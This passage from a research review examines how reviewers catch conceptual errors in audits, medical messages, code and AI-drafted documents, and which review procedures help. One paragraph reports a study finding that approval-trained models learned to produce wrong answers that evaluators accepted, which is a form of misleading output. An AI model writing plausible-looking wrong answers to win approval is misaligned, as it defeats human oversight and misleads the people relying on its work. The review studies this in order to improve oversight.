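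An experiment by Moeckel and Plumlee (1989), which Ballou summarises, suggests one way this happens. Auditors who were asked to recognise evidence from working papers they had reviewed sometimes mistook their own inferences for evidence they had seen. They were often as confident about these false memories as about the correct ones. An auditor who infers from a tidy file that somebody must have checked the year-end values may later falsely remember seeing evidence of the check.

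Beucler and colleagues found that people were less confident when they missed a false word. This is compatible with overconfidence, because people can be too confident on average and still feel slightly less sure about their wrong answers.

### Reporting an error after the review

Gold and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 190 auditors from six firms in Germany to study whether people report the errors they notice. They asked the auditors to imagine finding an error in a file after the review was over but before the client published its accounts. The error suggested that the accounts might be seriously wrong. The researchers varied whether the error was mechanical or conceptual, whether the auditor or a colleague had made it, and whether the office treated errors as something to learn from or to punish.

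Auditors were more willing to report errors in an office with an open attitude, and more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's. The open attitude mainly helped with colleagues' errors, which auditors in open offices were no longer reluctant to report. However, the office's attitude and who made the error mattered only for mechanical errors, not conceptual ones.

Perhaps people see a wrong method as a matter for professional discussion, so reporting it feels less like accusing somebody of carelessness. If so, auditors in a more forgiving office would report more arithmetic errors but no more errors of reasoning. But the experiment measured what auditors said they would do, and they would have more to lose in a real office. An auditor who reports an error at that stage also exposes the supervisor who has already approved the file.

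### Medical reports and proofs

Across these fields, the evidence that conceptual errors are harder to find is weaker than Panko's table suggests. The clearest evidence is still Shafto's small proofreading experiment. Anderson found large differences in detection within one spreadsheet, but they were between simple and complex errors rather than surface and conceptual ones. Panko's rows seem to combine studies with different people, tasks and errors, which may explain part of the fall in detection from one row to the next. In Carrasco's audit file, conceptual errors were easier to find than surface errors.

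Conceptual errors usually take more knowledge to recognise than surface errors, and the reviewer often also needs information that is not in the document. Medical reports and mathematical proofs are useful to consider because they separate these two difficulties, although detection rates from spreadsheets and audits cannot replace measurements in these fields.

A detection rate for medical reports is hard to interpret without knowing whether the reviewers had the images. Suppose a radiologist's report describes a fracture in the left wrist but recommends a cast for the right. Any attentive reader can catch this discrepancy. If the report says "left" throughout but the fracture is in the right wrist, even an expert needs the X-ray to see the error. If the radiologist overlooked a second fracture, the reviewer needs both the X-ray and the training to interpret it. Reviewers who had only the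 text could look for slips and contradictions, but their results would be weak evidence of how often a second radiologist would notice a wrong diagnosis.

The reader of a proof usually has everything needed to check it. A careful student can find a minus sign dropped in copying by comparing two lines. Dividing both sides of an equation by a quantity that could be zero is an error of reasoning, but the reader can also find it on the page, without any data or knowledge of a client's business. If experienced mathematicians missed many such reasoning errors, a lack of information could not explain it, and giving reviewers more background material would probably not help them much.

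## What changes when an AI system wrote the draft?

Almost all the reviewers discussed so far were checking work written by people. A language model asked to write the Leeds paragraph would almost certainly have avoided "teh", "form" for "from" and "its costs has". It could still have put York ten miles away, counted head-office rent as a saving and left out the redundancy pay. A reviewer would face the same conceptual errors in cleaner text, perhaps further apart. The reviewer might also trust the model more than a junior consultant, and would have a longer queue of drafts to check. Any of these differences could lower detection rates. The evidence for them is uneven, and hardly any of it directly compares AI drafts with human ones.

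### Clean prose as a sign of care

A reviewer who finds three surface errors in two sentences has some reason to check the author's arithmetic too. Reviewers don't get this warning from an AI draft, because it lacks such errors. It is hard to say how reliable the warning was in human drafts, because the best evidence is about complicated prose rather than spelling.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They used word frequencies to identify abstracts that an AI system had probably helped to write, and measured complexity by sentence and word length. They also checked whether each paper posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

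Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. An editor who had learned to treat complex prose as a weak sign of solid research would therefore do worse than chance if they judged AI-assisted papers that way.

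The study judges quality by whether a paper was published by mid-2024, which is a rough measure, especially for papers posted a few months earlier. The detection method misses authors who heavily rewrote the AI's text. If those authors are also more careful researchers, the papers it did detect would make AI-assisted work look worse than it is. The researchers didn't count errors of any kind, so although the study supports the general idea that polish has lost its value as a signal, it doesn't show that clean spelling was ever a useful one.

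Polish also seems to affect how much people change a draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) paid people with relevant expertise to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference. Each abstract was written by either a human or an AI system, and only some participants were told which. Those who weren't told changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones, often because they found the AI abstracts more readable.

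This difference in editing disappeared when authors knew the source, mainly because they edited the human abstracts less. Knowing the source had little effect on how they edited the AI abstracts, so telling reviewers that a machine wrote a text may not make them edit it more carefully. However, the abstracts contained no planted errors, and the AI abstracts may have received fewer edits because they needed fewer. Other experts who judged the edited versions accepted both kinds about equally often.

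If the prose no longer helps editors judge a paper, they may fall back on the author's reputation and institution, as Kusumegi and colleagues fear. An experiment at Microsoft suggests that these would be poor substitutes. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers review the same four pieces of code, with the author randomly labelled as junior or very senior. Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when the author was labelled as senior. They left about as many comments either way, so the label may have changed their verdict without changing how carefully they reviewed the code.

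### Do reviewers trust AI drafts too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists have also documented the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human's judgement even when the machine's is as good or better. Which of these affects a reviewer presumably depends on the task and on the reviewer's experience with the machine.

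In the best-known early experiment, first circulated in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 and a task chosen because the model handled it badly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that consultants with the model were faster than those without it but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. They may have trusted the model too much. Lijo points out that they may also have checked little because little depended on the answer, and the published data can't separate the two explanations. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

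Wen and colleagues (2024) raised a different worry, that training a model on human approval teaches it to write wrong answers that look right. Once a model had been trained this way, evaluators with only a few minutes per answer approved 24 percentage points more of its incorrect answers to reading questions and 18 points more of its incorrect programs. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and argued that bugs explain much of the effect.

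Later experiments are closer to ordinary review. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, including factual mistakes and harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises the results. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, which is close to the average, so the four must have been about equally hard to catch. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

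These doctors may well have trusted the drafts too much, but peer reviewers also missed about two thirds of the major errors in papers written by people. Biro and colleagues didn't test doctors on the same errors in drafts written by a colleague. Their experiment therefore can't show that AI authorship made any difference, but it does show that a doctor's approval is a weak safeguard for such messages.

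Outside the laboratory, medical staff reject many AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used only 19% of the drafts the system offered them. They did not accept drafts blindly, but people may discard a draft for its length or tone, and the drafts they keep may still contain errors.

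Human review of a machine's output can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of research on voice software in dentistry and medicine, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Much of this success is probably because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, and a doctor who dictated the note knows what it should say. The same review warns that omissions in AI-generated notes may be especially hard to spot.

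### Experts who had already done the work themselves

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both catches and false alarms when people reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience each watched 12 videos and scored them from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of teaching, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score.

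The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores rather than copy them, but did not say that any scores were planted. The analysis covered 26 planted errors. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the planted score at 1 or 2 out of 5.

| AI score shown to the expert | Share the experts disagreed with |
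|---|---|
| Planted error of 2 points | 29% |
| Planted error of 3 points | 41% |
| Planted error of 4 points | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |
| Correct scores (false alarms) | 10% |

A 44% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate give a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 3.05 for proofreaders looking for nonwords. The experts had advantages that few reviewers have. They had already scored every video themselves, and the researchers had left out planted errors that a viewer couldn't verify from the video. They still missed more than half of the errors, including 45% of those that turned a score of 1 into a 5 or a 5 into a 1.

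Part of the reason may be that the quality of teaching is a matter of opinion. The experts agreed only moderately before they saw the AI's scores, so some may sincerely have held the view that the researchers planted. An expert who was unsure and chose 3 also counted as having missed the error. The errors were wrong judgements about a video, so the rates for a false claim in a report could be quite different.

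The experts revised only 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad AI output without changing their own rating. But an expert who has already given a sensible score should keep it when the AI is wrong, so the low figure for planted errors is mostly good news. It suggests that these experts were fairly resistant to automation bias, perhaps because they had formed their own view first, unlike the doctors in the message experiment, who saw the AI's draft before writing anything.

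In code review, researchers have mostly found that a label saying the author used AI makes reviewers less lenient or has no effect. If people generally trusted machines too much, the label might have made them more lenient. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools themselves. At Microsoft, where 98% of the participants used AI to write code, the label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author, or on the number of comments.

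Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the label, which was part of a short description above the code. Others may not have believed the label "did not use AI" in a company where almost everyone uses it. A rating is also only indirect evidence of how carefully a reviewer looked for errors.

### Rare errors

As AI systems improve, reviewers will encounter fewer errors in their drafts, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in pictures of jumbled objects, somewhat like luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

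There is only partial evidence of the same effect in text. People were better at catching distorted questions like the one about Moses when such questions were more common. But nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on whole documents, such as giving some reviewers a report with thirty errors and others the same report with just one of those errors. About a fifth of the drafts in the doctors' experiment were faulty, and more than a fifth of the AI scores in the video experiment were planted errors. If rarity matters as much for documents as it does for pictures, detection rates in everyday use will be lower than in either experiment.

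Rarity could lower detection in two ways. Attention may simply drift, or reviewers may deliberately check less because they expect to find less. Lijo analyses deliberate checking with a simple model. If a draft contains an error, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. After V minutes of checking, the chance that it contains an error nobody has found is q·e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the time it can be expected to save later is more than a minute. If an error costs c minutes when it slips through and R minutes to fix when the reviewer finds it, the reviewer should stop when the remaining chance has fallen to κ/(c − R).

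This stopping point doesn't depend on q. In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to clear up if the reviewer misses it, so the reviewer should stop when the chance that an error remains falls to 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes of checking per draft for a system that makes an error in 10% of drafts, and about 4 minutes for one that makes an error in 2%. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better system saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until it is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile.

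The result changes if reviewers are wrong about the system. If a system makes errors in 10% of drafts but a reviewer believes the rate is only 1%, the reviewer will check each draft for less than a minute, and 8.5% of drafts will go out with an error. The reviewer will also spend over 11 minutes less on each draft, which a manager might well mistake for efficiency.

Real reviewers are unlikely to calculate like this. Lijo tested the idea only on an AI reviewer, which checked AI-written briefs against companies' official filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. An experiment that gave people true and false error rates would be more useful, because reviewers probably judge a system by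 the drafts they remember, and they can't remember errors they missed.

Rare errors also make false alarms a bigger problem, even if the reviewer stays just as alert. Because errors were common in the video experiment, more than half of the experts' objections were justified. If only one item in a hundred contained an error, a reviewer with the same detection and false-alarm rates would raise about 22 false alarms for each error caught. Most people would probably respond by objecting less often, and would then miss more real errors.

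### More drafts than people can review

AI systems also produce drafts faster than people can read them. The most detailed evidence comes from programming, where a colleague normally reviews each change to a program before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer.

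By the end of the study, AI tools had written about 90% of the changes, according to the company's own labels. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The changes had also become longer.

| Share of changes with… | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
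| A written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. If the shares in the table cover the same periods as the volume figures, the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number without one quadrupled. So people at this company did more careful reviewing in total, but it covered a much smaller share of the work.

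A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. When He and colleagues looked for signs of damage, they found little. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects.

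The defects they miss are probably the more conceptual ones, because developers undo a change when something visibly breaks. A billing program that applies the wrong discount rule may run for months before anybody notices. The company's labels may also have been more common on safer changes.

Other studies of code differ on how reviewers respond to AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-written changes received no review at all. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Research by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance and received about 9% more human comments. So when people do review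 AI-written code, they don't seem to approve it automatically, and the larger risk at this company was that nobody would review it.

Handing part of the review to AI systems may not relieve human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) asked developers how much difficulty they had with the volume of code to review. The results did not support the idea that using AI for review removes the problem. Interviews suggested that developers may turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review, which would hide any benefit in a survey.

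Doctors have a similar problem on a smaller scale. The New York system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so staff had extra text to look at for messages they would otherwise have read and closed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care doctors, that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. A doctor in that position has a strong incentive to edit less.

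It isn't clear how much detection falls when reviewers have less time for each document. Time spent made little difference to how well peer reviewers and readers of the heart failure report caught errors, but they chose how long to spend. A reviewer who has to check twice as many drafts in the same week has less choice, and may stop opening sources or redoing sums.

### Errors that nobody looked up

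The best-known failures of AI-written professional work mostly involve invented citations. Readers can't detect these factual errors from the wording, but anyone can find them with a search. In each of the following cases, the people responsible didn't do that search or checked the wrong source.

In 2025, Deloitte wrote a report for an Australian government department about the system that penalises unemployed people who don't meet their obligations. The version the department published cited works that don't exist and attributed a quotation to a court judgment that doesn't contain it. Chris Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, was immediately suspicious when he saw a citation to a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a scholar whose work he knew. Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000, and the corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. Presumably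 people at both Deloitte and the department read the report before publication, but apparently none of them looked up the references. A reviewer without Rudge's knowledge of the field could have found the same problem by searching for each title.

Lawyers have made the same mistake in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research submitted a document citing six court decisions that didn't exist. He had checked them by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were, but he hadn't looked them up in a database of court decisions. A colleague signed the document without reading the cases. The opposing lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the lawyer, his colleague and their firm $5,000. Courts in many countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar documents.

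Scientific reviewers have missed invented references too. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding about 100 in roughly 50 papers, or about 1% of those accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Several expert reviewers had read each paper, but they had probably concentrated on the method and results, as the medical reviewers did, and considered the reference list someone else's responsibility.

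Peer reviewers used to have some excuse for not checking that cited works exist. A person who types out a reference has usually seen the work, or at least another author's reference to it, so reviewers could fairly safely assume it existed even when the details were wrong. An AI system can produce a perfectly formatted reference to a work that doesn't exist. A tidy reference list, like elaborate prose, is now weaker evidence that somebody has done the reading.

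These cases provide little evidence of how well people detect conceptual errors, because nobody had tried the check that would have exposed them. The doctors' experiment doesn't distinguish doctors who sent a faulty reply without thinking about the doubtful sentence from those who thought about it and judged it correct. Researchers could separate the two by pointing to the sentence afterwards and asking whether it is true. Shafto did something similar when she marked the errors in some of her proofreading passages.

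Reviewers can miss an error even when they are checking the passage that contains it. One of the teaching videos placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, although it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts were scoring the video for factual accuracy, and all of them accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system had flagged the error. Requiring someone to look up every reference would have prevented the embarrassment at Deloitte, but these experts would have had to realize that they needed to consult a biologist or a textbook.

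### A comparison nobody has made

A test of whether AI drafts are harder to review would put the same errors into human and AI drafts, give the drafts to similar groups of reviewers and count the errors each group reports. No such trial appears to have been published. Butler and colleagues came closest. Three of their four pieces of code contained planted bugs, two in each of two pieces and four in the third, but every reviewer saw the same code and only the labels differed.

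The researchers counted the reviewers' comments, however, and did not report how many of the bugs the reviewers found. Someone who wrote two comments about variable names would score the same as someone who found two bugs. Some participants left no comments on buggy code, and the researchers eventually required at least one. The labels also described a human author who had or hadn't used AI, so the experiment doesn't show how people review code they believe a machine wrote on its own.

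Changing only the label tests whether reviewers' beliefs about the author matter. It can't test whether AI prose makes errors harder to notice, because everybody reads the same text. Hazra and colleagues varied both the text and the information about its source, but they had no list of errors to score against. A trial that combined their design with planted errors could separate the two effects, which may work in opposite directions if people distrust AI authors but find their writing easy to accept. Butler and colleagues could probably answer part of the question with their existing data, by matching their reviewers' comments to the planted bugs.

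## Which review procedures help people find conceptual errors?

Most reviewers in these studies read a draft from beginning to end and noted whatever seemed wrong. Software engineers, journal editors and auditing firms have tried more deliberate procedures, and some have tested them in controlled experiments, nearly always on drafts written by people. The best results came from giving each reviewer a specific, demanding task or from adding a reviewer with specialist knowledge. Giving the usual reviewers a checklist helped very little.

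### Questions that make reviewers use the document

In 1985, the software engineers Parnas and Weiss proposed "active design reviews" because they thought ordinary reviews gave people too much to read and, in large meetings, little chance to talk to the author. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes their alternative. The designers write a questionnaire that reviewers can answer only by studying the design closely. Reviewers might have to write a piece of code that carries out part of the design, for example. The reviewers and designers then hold several small meetings, each about one aspect of the design, such as whether its assumptions are consistent and detailed enough.

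If a manager asks the reviewer of the Leeds report whether the savings look right, the reviewer can glance at them and say yes. To list the payments that would stop in the month after the closure, the reviewer has to decide whether the head-office rent is one of them. Asking for a list of the payments that the closure would trigger would probably expose the missing redundancy pay, because the reviewer couldn't copy that list from the report.

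The best evidence comes from two laboratory experiments, which suggest that readers notice more when they have to do something with the content. Answering questions about the content helped readers in Hacker's experiment find errors of meaning. In the other experiment, a question about Moses and the Red Sea helped people notice that a question about the Ark wrongly named Moses instead of Noah. Neither experiment used a professional document.

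How well the method works depends on who writes the questions. Parnas and Weiss had the authors write them. Authors know the design best, but they can't ask about something they never thought of. A consultant who forgot redundancy pay, for example, is unlikely to write a question about it.

### Scenarios and checklists for software requirements

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested a related method. They gave 48 computer science graduate students two requirements specifications, documents that set out what a program must do. One was for a car's cruise control and the other for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator. The first had 26 known faults and the second had 42, none of them planted by the researchers. Some faults were omissions, such as a missing function. Others were statements that were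 wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent with another part of the document.

The students worked in teams of three, using one of three methods:

- Unguided readers received a list of fault types and no other help.
- Checklist readers also received detailed questions based on several companies' checklists, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- Scenario readers each received a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. One member of the team looked for inconsistent data types, another for violations of safety properties, and the third for ambiguous or missing information.

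Every team inspected both documents, and some switched methods between them. Teams that began with scenarios had to keep using them, because the researchers worried that people who had learned the procedures would still apply them when they were supposed to read without guidance.

The scenario teams found a larger share of the faults than the others, and the checklist teams did no better than the unguided ones. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and got the same result. The professionals formed only six teams and carried out 12 inspections, four with each method, so their results are weak evidence on their own, but they make it less likely that scenarios help only students.

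Porter and Votta think checklists fail because their questions are too general and come with no method for answering them. The comparison also put the checklists at a disadvantage, because the unguided readers already had a list of fault types. It may have favoured the scenarios, because the same researchers wrote them and compiled the list of faults. The documents were short by industry standards and, unlike a consultant's report, were mostly in a formal notation of tables that suits step-by-step checking.

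Team members read separately, then met to combine their findings. The meetings produced no net improvement, because the new faults found there were offset by faults that members had found alone but the team failed to report. Panko's spreadsheet groups also gained nothing from meeting.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original materials and got partly different results. They had some trouble applying the materials in a setting with a different culture and skills. Other researchers tested perspective-based reading, in which one reviewer reads as a user of the program, another as its designer and another as its tester. Regnell explains in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* that this method assumes people with different perspectives find different defects and so find more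 between them. Some experiments found that it beat ordinary reading and others didn't. Most of these experiments used students.

Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, tried to isolate the effect of step-by-step instructions. All of their 43 graduate students read from a particular perspective, using either a scenario that gave such instructions or a checklist written for that perspective. The researchers found no evidence that the scenario helped students find more defects or find them faster, and the students were happier with the checklist. A study of 43 people could have missed a difference, but the result suggests that scenario readers may do well because each has a narrow task, and that the instructions matter less.

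### Dividing errors between reviewers

Giving reviewers narrower tasks does not always help. The professional auditing literature advised seniors to look for mechanical errors and managers to look for conceptual ones, and each rank is better than the other at finding its assigned type. Bamber and Ramsay asked half of their 74 auditors to review a file in this way and the other half to look for everything. The specialised reviewers were less accurate. They also took longer on average, according to *Research Summary 13* (Bamber and Ramsay, 2001).

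This is compatible with seniors and managers having different strengths. Managers may be better at finding conceptual errors, but seniors still find some that managers miss. Suppose that seniors find 50% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, while managers find 40% and 45%. If both look for everything and miss errors independently, together they will find 70% of the mechanical errors and about 62% of the conceptual ones. If each looks only for the type they are better at finding, the figures fall to 50% and 45%. Specialisation would have to make each of them much better at their own task to match the results of both looking for everything.

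That arithmetic explains why a divided review can find less in total, but not why the specialised reviewers were slower. One possible reason is that reviewers can't immediately tell which kind of error they have found. When a figure disagrees with an earlier page, the reviewer has to investigate whether the preparer copied it wrongly or used the wrong procedure. A senior who is supposed to leave conceptual errors to the manager may waste time deciding whose problem it is, or stop investigating too early. The auditors were probably also more used to looking for both kinds of error, since surveys suggest that this is common in practice.

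It is harder to explain why narrow tasks helped in software and hurt in auditing. The scenario readers had instructions for finding their assigned faults, whereas the auditors may only have known which errors to look for. But Lanubile and Calefato's students did no worse with a focused checklist than with instructions, which counts against this explanation. The fault classes in the software experiment were also much narrower than "conceptual errors", and perhaps easier to recognise. Until somebody tests both kinds of division on the same documents, it seems safer to add a narrow task to a full review than to replace the full review with one.

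### Reporting guidelines in peer review

Medical journals have run the largest trials of checklists, using reporting guidelines such as CONSORT, which target omissions. The results depend mostly on who does the checking.

Reminding the usual reviewers to check specific items made almost no difference. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two trials with medical journals, one on reports of randomised trials and the other on protocols, or plans for trials. For half of the papers, editors emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, with explanations, and asked them to check each one. In the 243 published reports, authors adequately reported an average of 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't. In the 178 protocols, the figures were 46.1%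 and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Speich and colleagues assessed only the published articles, so reviewers may have ignored the email, or authors may not have made the changes reviewers asked for.

Many journals also make authors submit a completed checklist with the paper. That doesn't help much either, because editors and reviewers often overlook the checklist, according to *Enhancing reporting through structure* (2024).

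Adding a person to do the checking works better. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested this on 24 papers at *BMJ Open*. A PhD student who had spent two years working on reporting guidelines checked half the papers against eight CONSORT items and sent the authors specific requests. After revision, those papers adequately reported 1.43 more of the eight items than papers that had only ordinary review. That figure includes estimated scores for six papers that the editors rejected. Without them, the difference was 1.75 items. Of the nine checked papers that their authors returned, six received full marks. Checking the eight items took an average of 87 minutes per paper.

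An earlier trial in the BMJ was less conclusive. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) covered 92 papers at *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly journal in Barcelona. Fifty-one were assigned an extra review by a senior statistician, who worked through the relevant reporting guideline and made about 13 requests per paper. Three junior statisticians, who did not know which papers had received the extra review, scored the papers from 1 to 5. In the extra-review group, 43% of papers improved, compared with 20% of the others. But the average benefit was only 0.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.54, so chance could explain it. Authors also followed the statistician's requests less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers.

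The same journal had already tested a statistical reviewer without tying the job to a guideline. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, analysed 115 papers. Each paper got an extra reviewer with expertise in statistics, a guideline sent to its usual reviewers, both, or neither. The statistical reviewer improved papers by an average of 5.5 points on a scale from 36 to 180, compared with 0.9 points for the guideline. Some of the 5.5 points may come from having a third reader.

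The confidence intervals in that article look too narrow. It gives the effect of the statistical reviewer as 4.3 to 6.7 points, but with 115 papers and a standard deviation of 6.4, the interval should be about 3.2 to 7.8, which would still show a clear benefit. The corrected interval for the guideline would be about −1.4 to 3.2, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from enclosing a guideline.

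*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined the results of such trials up to 2015. Adding a statistical reviewer raised the quality of the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations, while a checklist raised it by 0.19, which was not significant. Each average comes from only two trials, all by the same research team at *Medicina Clínica*. The checklist average also combines the 2007 trial, which only enclosed a guideline, with the 2011 trial, in which a statistician applied one. Given the later results, those two procedures should not be averaged together.

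### Does better reporting mean better reasoning?

These trials measured how completely authors reported their research, and a paper can fully describe a biased randomisation. Even the Barcelona team's broad scale measures the quality of the report, not of the research.

The 2007 trial comes closest to measuring reasoning, because its raters scored 36 aspects of each paper. Adding a statistical reviewer significantly improved ten of them, including the study design and the quantitative methods. It did not significantly improve the aspects that bear most directly on whether a paper claims more than its results support: the discussion of limitations, the generalisation of the results, and the strength and tone of the conclusions. Enclosing a guideline improved two aspects and made two worse, one of them generalisation. With 36 comparisons, about two would reach significance by chance.

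Blanco and colleagues point out that authors can often fix bad reporting during review but often can't fix faults of method. Researchers can't randomise patients again after a trial has ended, for example. A statistician who notices such a fault may persuade the editor to reject the paper, which won't improve it, so measuring how much papers improve will miss some of the reviewer's value. Faults in a business report are easier to fix, because its writers can usually recalculate a saving before the client sees it.

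More complete reporting can still improve reasoning indirectly, because it gives a knowledgeable reader more to check, but none of these trials tested whether reviewers then found more faults. An organisation can therefore expect a checklist to expose material missing from its reports, if somebody actually works through it, but a completed checklist is not evidence that the argument is sound.

### Redoing the work

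Reperformance means independently redoing a piece of the work. In the reputation experiment discussed earlier, Asare and McDaniel (1996) found that auditors did more of it when they did not know the preparer. The extra work did not help them find more misclassified items or wrong conclusions, and in the complex task they found fewer wrong conclusions.

The experiment varied how well reviewers knew the preparer and let them decide how much of the work to redo. Reviewers who did not know the preparer may have chosen the wrong parts to redo. To measure the effect of redoing work, researchers would have to assign some reviewers to redo specific steps and prevent others from redoing them.

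A reviewer can also repeat the original mistake when redoing the work. Someone who adds up the Leeds depot's costs again will get the same £2.1 million, which still includes head-office rent. That check would catch an arithmetic error but not the wrong method. To catch the wrong method, the reviewer would have to start from the client's question and work out what the company would stop paying, ideally without looking at the consultant's list of costs.

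### Answering before reading

Reviewers who form their own answer before seeing the draft should be less likely to accept a plausible answer merely because it is already on the page. A conceptual error can also then show up as a difference between the two answers. If the reviewer has written down a saving of £1.6 million and the report gives £2.1 million, anybody can see that the figures differ, even if it takes an expert to decide which is right.

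The main evidence comes from the teaching experts who scored videos before seeing an AI system's scores. They seldom changed their scores when the AI was wrong, but no comparison group saw the AI's scores first, so the experiment doesn't show how much scoring first helped. The doctors who edited AI-drafted messages didn't write their own answers first, but their task and errors were too different from the teaching experts' for a fair comparison.

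Working out an independent answer takes nearly as much work as the original if the reviewer has to produce the whole report, but it may take only minutes for a few central figures or conclusions. Its value also depends on the reviewer's own method. A reviewer who would also have included the head-office rent will arrive at the same wrong figure and feel more confident about it.

### Pace and separate passes

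Many guides advise reviewers to slow down. Software engineering guidelines, for example, limit inspection meetings to two hours to prevent exhaustion and give about 1,000 lines a day as a typical pace for people reading code alone. These figures are recommendations and have not been shown by measurement to be optimal.

The direct evidence that slower reading helps is weak. Readers who took longer over the heart failure report did only slightly better. In the BMJ training trial, trained and untrained reviewers alike spent nearly two hours on a paper and still missed most of the major errors. But people in both studies chose their own pace, and those who found a paper difficult may have taken longer over it, which would hide some of the benefit of extra time. The results therefore don't show that a manager can safely halve the time for a review.

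Reviewers can also divide the work by time instead of by person, making a separate pass for each type of error. *A Review of Software Inspections* describes Knight and Myers's "phased inspections", in which inspectors look for one class of defect at a time and the author corrects those defects before the next phase begins. There is some indirect support for this approach. Proofreaders read differently depending on which errors they are looking for, and a typo can distract people from a false word in the same sentence. Reviewers might therefore do better to read for the argument before looking for typos, or to have someone else remove the typos first.

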